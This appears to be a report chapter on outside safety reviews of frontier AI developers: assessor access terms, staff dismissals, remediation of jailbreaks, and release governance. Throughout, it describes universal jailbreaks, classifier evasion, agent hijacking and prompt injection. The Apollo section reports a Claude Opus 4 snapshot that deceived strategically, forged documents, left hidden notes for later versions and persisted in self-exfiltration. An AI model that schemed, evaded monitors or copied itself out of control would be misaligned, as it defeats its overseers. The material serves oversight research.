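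A reviewer can at least mark where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic risk report that contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. The risk report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the models, so the number of redactions would have been a poor measure of how much readers had to take on trust.

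Publishing the reasoning behind a review matters more because the science is unsettled. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If a report gives only the reviewer's judgement, other researchers cannot check the reasoning or improve the method. But publishing everything could help attackers, so a fair redaction clause would name narrow categories and let the reviewer say how the redactions affect its conclusions.

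The agreement also needs a procedure for resolving disputes about access and redactions. If a reviewer can appeal only to the manager who refused its request, the refusal is effectively final.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 apply these terms to four assessors, each with its own question and conditions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give the assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, which could include source code and monitoring systems.

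**Apollo Research** is asking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Its announcement, which thezvi quoted at length, sets out four claims for its six-person team to test over four months:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
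- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will get selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them.

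Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding solely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In return, Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its work. It can list questions it could not assess, explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, and say when OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, but OpenAI would not confirm it and the logs were missing, Apollo could not publish the claim. It could say that OpenAI declined a request for confirmation and that this weakens Apollo's conclusion about detecting subversion. Readers would learn that evidence was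 missing, but not whether the missing fact was serious.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It has access to the checkpoints, the monitoring records, and records of the model's behaviour in training and tests. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

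Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It has published the fullest account of its terms. Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI said the access includes researchers who can provide context.

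OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so it would learn of a serious failure in one of these models, but Transluce could not describe the failure to the public. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also bypass the people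 running the project and approach the committee directly, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

**Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. This comes closest to white-box access, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work proceeds. thezvi thought it looked much like contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may still make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence of independent scrutiny than an assessment meant mainly for the public.

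Press accounts of the METR and Goodfire agreements do not give the agreements' length, redaction rules or dispute procedures. Readers of the eventual reports should look for those terms before relying on the conclusions.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and on 15 October it announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

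Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarised a TechCrunch report. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the removed material. This gives METR more freedom than the assessor had under the 2025 OpenAI contract extract, which required written approval to publish at all. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

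METR's terms are also the exception among Anthropic's own evaluators. The company is developing three tiers:

1. Reviewers investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is examining the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Reviewers get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
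3. Reviewers get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was the only one at this level in October.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two chapters of the August risk report under 20 October and 5 November. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so these two reviews are not clear evidence of what the new access makes possible.

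Even reviewers with broad access may have too few people to read the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people could not audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get teams of examiners and decades of established process. His firm sells security services, but METR and Redwood Research did face this problem after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

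### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics judged OpenAI's November terms against Sam Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Informal messages can show that engineers doubted a test long before anyone wrote a report about it.

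Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they investigated. It also quoted METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check the magazine's conclusions against the terms themselves. thezvi complained that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

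OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

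The assessors are getting more access than outside reviewers at OpenAI usually had, but clearly less than was promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An assessment with a narrow scope can still be useful. METR might answer its question about one training run very well, but that answer would not support a general claim that OpenAI's models or procedures are safe.

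### The three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

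Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

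Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the researchers' open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

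OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said the company remained committed to embedded assessors. They gave no further details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

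The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not published its findings, and it has not confirmed the conversations in which the researchers say they were given reasons. Both accounts are also compatible with the possibility that the researchers did breach policy, but that OpenAI would have treated other employees more leniently for the same breach.

Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may say less to the next assessor, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Written rules on what staff may share, and a named person who can quickly clear doubtful cases, would protect employees from later accusations and make a genuine leak easier to prove.

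## From a reported problem to a fix

Written rules and a named contact help a reviewer get a finding to the developer. The developer must then confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, choose a remedy and check that the remedy works, often with a launch date approaching. A finding can get lost at any of these steps, even if everyone who saw it agreed that it mattered.

### The working cycle

In a useful report, the reviewer names the exact version and settings, lists the steps that produced the problem, states how often they worked and attaches the transcripts. The reviewer should also note any help that an ordinary user would lack, such as a view of a filter's scores, because this affects how serious the problem is.

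Someone at the developer then tries to reproduce the problem. Models answer partly at random, so one failed attempt proves little. If an attack works one time in ten, an engineer who stops after five tries will miss it about 59% of the time.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "rapid remediation" team for problems that emerge after launch. The team may check that an attack is reproducible and that OpenAI's systems missed it, patch those systems, update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. A developer needs the same arrangement for findings that arrive before launch.

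A severity rating combines the harm an attack could do with how easily someone could carry it out. Retries matter a great deal because an attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time, unless the failures alert someone. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker in a closed test environment, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

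The developer can then choose among five remedies:

- **Patch.** Engineers change a filter, rule or setting to stop a known attack. This is quick, but a variation on the attack may still get through.
- **Retraining.** Further training of the model or its filters can cover a wider range of attacks. It takes longer and may change other behaviour, so reviewers may have to repeat earlier tests.
- **Redesign.** The developer changes how its safeguards fit together in order to remove a whole class of weakness.
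- **Restriction.** The developer withholds a feature or limits who can use it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with its memory switched off, to reduce the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.
- **Acceptance.** The developer releases the model with the problem and gives its reasons.

Some reports lead to no change because the developer decides that nothing is wrong. Sixteen attacks on ChatGPT Agent exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. For each one, OpenAI either issued a patch or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many it patched. The number of serious reports is therefore an upper limit on the number of fixes.

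Patches can also block harmless use by ordinary users. On a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, OpenAI's main monitor for ChatGPT Agent caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of everything it flagged was harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more dangerous material but also block more legitimate science. Red-teamers reported 25 cases where the product was already too cautious, and such reports should go through the same cycle as other reports.

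In a retest, the reviewer repeats the original attack, tries variations on it and checks that harmless requests still work. The successful attacks should then become permanent tests, so that the developer notices if a later change brings the weakness back. OpenAI's difficult test set for its monitor included jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Such test sets need maintenance. NIST reported that CAISI staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, a public framework for testing whether attackers can hijack an agent, and tried new attacks developed with UK AISI. If a developer retests only with old attacks, a good score may just mean that its filters block those particular attacks.

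The last step is to record the finding, the versions tested, the severity rating, the remedy, the retest, and whether the fix reached the released version. The division of work suggested below is based partly on the cases that follow.

| Step | Who should own it | How a finding gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The reviewer, writing to one named contact at the developer | It stays in a chat message or in the notes of a meeting |
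| Reproduction | An engineer from the team that runs the affected system | The engineer uses a newer version or other settings, fails, and closes the report |
| Severity rating | A safety lead who is not responsible for the launch date, with the reviewer's own rating kept alongside | Two flaws look harmless separately, and nobody considers them together |
| Remedy | The team that owns the component, with a senior manager signing any acceptance | The problem falls between two teams, and each expects the other to act |
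| Retest | The reviewer who found the problem, or another outsider | The reviewer's access ends before the fix is ready |
| Record | A coordinator who follows each finding until someone closes it | Engineers fix one version and the company releases another |

The coordinator matters most when people are busy. Six owners can each do their part properly and still lose a finding when one hands it to the next.

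### Seven attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle between May and August 2025. Their teams met about once a week, as needed, and OpenAI's technical staff worked directly with the institute on specific problems. When UK AISI's results suggested a weakness, OpenAI built special configurations for further testing, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

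Over four rounds of testing and patching, UK AISI found seven universal attacks, meaning jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests. The institute began with OpenAI's older o3 model and an earlier set of safeguards, but all seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. An attack found on one version can therefore still work on a later product that uses the same safeguards. OpenAI counts these seven attacks separately from the dozen or more vulnerability reports the institute filed over the whole period, and does not explain how the two figures overlap.

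OpenAI also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. Using the same attacks for both can make the improvement look larger than it is, because a monitor may learn to recognise those attacks but not new ones. The institute reduced that risk by continuing to look for new attacks, by hand and with automated tools.

When OpenAI published the ChatGPT Agent system card on 17 July, it had patched all seven attacks, but no outside reviewer had yet confirmed the updated system. OpenAI planned to give it to UK AISI for further testing. The two organizations continued testing and fixing problems after the July launch, until GPT-5 was released in August.

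OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. In ordinary use, those flags would probably get the attacker banned. Unlike a real attacker, the institute could read the monitors' reasoning and work without the risk of a ban, because OpenAI had switched off account bans. Some of its attacks would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

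This is good evidence that attacks had become harder, though the institute could evidently still find them. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release. Getting the model to break some rule is easier than defeating every layer of its biological safeguards, so these claims do not contradict UK AISI's view. But they show why a strong result for one set of safeguards should not be generalized to the whole model.

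### Anthropic's redesigned filters

CAISI and UK AISI tested several early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes worked on them before and after Anthropic deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. During critical phases, Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

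Anthropic lists several kinds of weakness and responded to them differently. It patched the filters against planted text that made them misclassify the material they were checking. It also improved detection so that the filters would recognise harmful requests however they were disguised. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and in September 2025 Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

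The testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's standard detection missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness rather than block only that encoding.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments on model safety* attributed the redesign to the severity of the jailbreak. Anthropic's explanation was that the attack exposed an underlying weakness, which is a better reason for a redesign. A very dangerous attack may depend on one wrong setting that an engineer can correct in an afternoon. A less dangerous one may work because the filter never receives the relevant part of the conversation, and then each patch leaves room for another variation. Before deciding on a redesign, the developer can ask reviewers to vary the attack after the first patch. If small variations keep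 getting through, the fault is probably in the design.

Redesign takes time, so it is most practical when testers have prototypes. Anthropic gave its testers prototypes, along with versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences, which showed them what each layer contributed.

Anthropic says the institutes found weaknesses both before and after deployment but does not date the individual findings. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the redesign came before the release of Opus 4, between Opus 4 and 4.1, or later. They also cannot tell how many of the listed problems the institutes caught before release.

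Testers can also point out a structural weakness without producing a complete attack. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities that defeated some layers of its defences. It warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI's description of the test includes neither a fix nor a reason for leaving the design as it was. FAR.AI still considered the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, so OpenAI may have been reasonable to accept the weakness. But this kind of warning is easy to overlook because engineers have no working attack to reproduce and nothing obvious to patch.

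### The flaws in the released ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how hard it can be to rate a flaw's severity. CAISI found two flaws in the released product and at first thought OpenAI's security measures made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found that an attacker could get around those measures by hijacking the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and would have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

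CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers made the initial judgement, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. I follow OpenAI's account because CyberScoop was summarising it.

A reviewer who stopped at the first judgement might have filed two minor reports or none. The team found the connection because it had specialists in both computer security and AI agents. A company that sends software flaws to its security team and hijacking attacks to its AI safety team could easily miss such a combination, even if both teams are careful. Low-rated findings are worth reassessing when someone discovers a new attack technique or the product gains a new tool.

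OpenAI fixed the vulnerability quickly, within one business day, but that figure does not include the time users had the vulnerable product. OpenAI does not say how long that was, or whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix.

The case supports ongoing dialogue more than a single check before release. Knowledge from its early access helped CAISI attack the released product. If the arrangement had ended at launch, OpenAI would have depended on someone else to find the flaws and choose to report them. Reviewers who stay on can also test the complete product, including parts the developer finished last, and apply techniques discovered after the review began.

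A longer check before release might have found the same flaws, if they were already there. But attackers would have kept working after it ended. A developer can get more from early access if it agrees in advance that the same team will return after launch, and keeps a contact ready to receive the team's reports.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In artificial scenarios it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it inside or outside Anthropic.

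Anthropic published the advice in its system card for the Claude 4 models. It said the findings largely matched its own observations, and attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot deferring too readily to harmful instructions in its system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost.

While investigating this fault, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think the omission was the only cause, and it made several kinds of changes to the training. In one set of tests, the early snapshots almost always complied with system prompt instructions to help sell sham medical products. The final model complied much less often, at about the rate of earlier Claude models.

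Apollo's results independently confirmed that the problem was serious. Anthropic had already seen it, though, so Apollo cannot take sole credit for the fix.

Anthropic released the final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic believed, based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit tool, that the model would now behave roughly like other deployed models. Anthropic (2025) later explained in its pilot report on sabotage risk that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. Withholding the details kept the tests out of training data, but it also prevented Anthropic from running an exact retest alone.

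The substitute retest also had a possible weakness. Anthropic had used the tools behind its automated audit to create a few dozen training prompts, so the model had been trained on a small amount of material resembling the test. Anthropic argued that this was far too little to affect the results, and saw no appreciable change in behaviour even in the narrow areas the prompts covered.

Apollo Research tested the released model after launch, and *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compared the two versions on 19 June, four weeks after the release. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge.

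When Apollo told the model that only its goal mattered, the released version schemed at about the same overall rate as the early snapshot, with no statistically significant difference. It improved on four tasks and got worse on three. When Apollo gave the model a goal without stressing it, or gave it no goal at all, the rate fell by about half. That improvement was significant, but the rate stayed higher than that of any Sonnet model, Anthropic's smaller line.

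The retraining therefore helped most where the prompt put the least pressure on the model. Anthropic had been most confident about the fault it understood best, the model's obedience to extreme instructions, but Apollo measured no clear improvement there. The two organisations used different scenarios, so both results could be right. An outside retest before launch would have shown the disagreement while Anthropic could still investigate it.

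A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card overall but thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final tests. Another reason to bring testers back after a fix is that they keep running into an obvious fault while it is present and may attribute subtler problems to it. They can look for those problems properly only after the developer has removed the obvious one.

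Anthropic also reported a fix that came too late. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it would usually continue. Ordinary training had not substantially discouraged this, and Anthropic added targeted training only near the end, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic accepted it because it considered its security strong enough to stop such an attempt and because models generally avoided starting one. Anthropic disclosed the remaining behaviour and its reasons for accepting it, so readers can judge the decision for themselves.

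Apollo was later unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or which safeguards Anthropic planned to use, and its tests were hard to relate to real deployment. It had meant the advice as a "soft recommendation" about one checkpoint, which would apply until Anthropic had investigated further and done more safety training. Some readers took it differently, although Fortune (2025) made clear that the advice concerned an early version.

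Apollo proposed a better wording, in which it would have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment. That gives the developer a task, but Apollo could also have named a result that would satisfy it, so that both sides would know when to close the finding. For example, a reviewer might ask that, without urging, the model scheme no more often than the previous model on the reviewer's own tests.

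In 2026 Apollo Research tested near-final checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, so those results should apply more closely to the released models than its results from an early version of Opus 4 did.

### The review of the gpt-oss method

The reviewers of gpt-oss examined OpenAI's retraining experiment, so they were looking for errors in the evidence. OpenAI needed a sound result before release because a developer cannot recall or patch a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

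Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained a near-final version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then tried to maximise its abilities in biology and hacking. On OpenAI's own tests, the resulting models generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed under its threshold for "High" risk. On four tests from SecureBio, the biology version performed about as well as o3. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them.

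The reviewers could change this conclusion only by changing the experiment. OpenAI says they identified gaps relevant to the release decision and that their feedback altered the final training process. In its summary of the review, OpenAI does not name any individual recommendation, but refers readers to the paper and the gpt-oss system card for the ones it adopted. Wallace and colleagues thank METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for their feedback, but do not attribute a particular change to any of them in the main text. The system card is therefore the place to start when judging the adopted and declined items.

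The paper's limitations show how to usefully explain why something was left undone, whether or not a reviewer had raised the point. Wallace and colleagues did not give competing open models the same malicious training because they lacked the capacity. This understates what the competitors could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the error is on the side of caution. Other gaps bias the results toward understating the danger. The training dataset was small, the tools were simple, and nobody restored the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

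When a developer declines a recommendation, it should say whether the omission is likely to make its assessment understate or overstate the risk. A lack of resources may explain the decision, but readers also need to know whether the missing work could have revealed a greater danger.

### What the cases share

In the three cases involving government institutes, testers had much more access than the public product offers, and stayed in contact long enough to build on earlier findings. Some fixes also addressed more than the reported attack. For example, Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one jailbreak, and OpenAI used successful attacks to measure how well its monitors worked.

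Outside retesting was less consistent. UK AISI returned for several rounds, but Apollo measured Anthropic's changes only after the model's public release. No outside retest has been published for the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found. Retesting is easy to skip because by then the developer believes it has fixed the problem and everyone involved has other work.

Most of what is publicly known about these cases comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI's favourable view comes from OpenAI's post. Companies choose which collaborations to describe and have little reason to list findings that they ignored or failed to fix. The accounts show that the cycle can work, but not how often it fails. Whether it prevented failures that would otherwise have happened is harder to establish. Apollo published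 its own measurements, which show a mixed result that the system card alone would not have revealed.

Developers have begun to report outside tests in more detail. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections for CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular. But a separate section does not guarantee that readers learn what happened to each finding. Developers are right to withhold the details of attacks, but they could safely publish how many serious findings they received, how many they fixed or accepted, and how many of the fixes an outsider retested before release.

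## Deciding on release when no reviewer can approve or refuse

In the voluntary arrangements of the US and the UK, the developer always makes the release decision, after the reviewers have reported and it has made its fixes. How much the reviewers' work should count depends on what kind of statement they have made.

### Comments, results, assurance and approval

| What the reviewer gives | What the developer should do next | What the public may conclude |
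|---|---|---|
| **Comments**: advice or objections, such as the recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment | Answer each one in writing and give a reason for any it declines | Someone outside the company had a chance to object |
| **A test result**: what one version did under stated conditions, such as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Compare it with a limit set beforehand, and check that it still holds for the launch version | That version behaved this way in those tests |
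| **An assurance statement**: a judgement on whether the developer's own safety claim holds up, and how sure the reviewer is | Correct any claim the reviewer could not support, and tell the reviewer when an assumption changes | The claim is credible to the stated degree, for the systems the reviewer examined |
| **An approval**: permission from a body with authority | Wait for it, then keep to its conditions | The release met that body's requirements, which is not proof that the model is harmless |

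A developer has to wait to release only when it needs a reviewer's approval. The other steps are good practice and become mandatory only if a contract or law requires them. Regulators of drugs and aircraft can grant or refuse approval, but UK AISI, CAISI, METR and the other reviewers described so far cannot.

People easily mistake a reviewer's advice or findings for a decision about release. Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 was a comment on one checkpoint, though it sounded like a refusal. A reader can make the opposite mistake by taking a system card's mention of testing by a government institute as approval. Suppose the institute found that a model completed three of ten hacking exercises. Someone, usually the developer, still has to decide how many is too many.

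### How far to trust an assurance statement

The value of an assurance statement depends on the checking behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor verified and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Work involved | A conclusion it could support | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
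|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, mostly through queries, plus some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with grey-box access, safety cases, decision records and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
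| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and a view of major decisions as the company makes them | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

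The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

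These assurance levels describe how far others can rely on a reviewer's conclusion, while the similarly named access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what a reviewer may use. A reviewer who has white-box access but runs only one hurried test provides little assurance.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could carry out such audits, so they may benefit if companies commission more of them. Their list of what each level can miss is more persuasive because it works against that interest.

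Even at AAL-4, an auditor only confirms facts about the company and its models. Someone still has to judge whether those facts justify a release.

### What dialogue cannot guarantee

Even when a developer and its reviewers work together closely, four things may remain uncertain: whether the findings are complete, whether the developer acts on them, whether the public gets the model the reviewers tested, and whether the developer delays the release for any of this. Each missing guarantee has a partial substitute.

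Findings are rarely complete, because reviewers examine only some of what a company runs. A large developer has internal research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about a well-controlled flagship product and miss a riskier system in the same company. Parts that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when software splits the request into innocent-looking steps.

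Publication is the available substitute for a reviewer who can approve or refuse release. If reviewers publish their methods and list what they did not examine, other researchers can examine those areas. This does not help with a flaw that everyone overlooked, and the confidentiality terms described earlier limit what reviewers can disclose.

Before release, a developer can answer each of the reviewers' findings in writing, saying whether it fixed the problem, accepted it or disputes it. The company's board, a court or a regulator can then see later who accepted a problem and why, although a written response can't force a fix.

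The released model may differ from the one tested because of the changes described earlier, or because the developer altered the rules that decide which of several models answers a request. The substitute is to retest the launch version with its real settings. At AAL-2, auditors would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that the public is getting the model they examined. That check could reveal a swapped model but might not reveal a weakened filter. Brundage and colleagues also found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

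If no reviewer can delay a release, the developer can instead make a commitment before testing begins. It should state what result would stop the launch, who will check for it, and what would allow the launch to go ahead. An outsider could check a commitment such as "We will not launch until UK AISI confirms that the universal jailbreaks it reported no longer work", whereas "We will launch when the risk is acceptable" leaves the decision to the company's later judgement.

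Voluntary commitments can also change, and companies would be most tempted to loosen them when a rival launches a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not increase.

### How OpenAI decides

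OpenAI decides internally whether to release a model. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two documents the group works from. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. The group then estimates the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

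If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment during development and after deployment. It lists outside experts as a source of evidence, alongside the company's own evaluations, market analysis and monitoring of released products. Outside reviewers can therefore affect the recommendation, but the framework gives them no vote on it.

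Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and released it. Later that month it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

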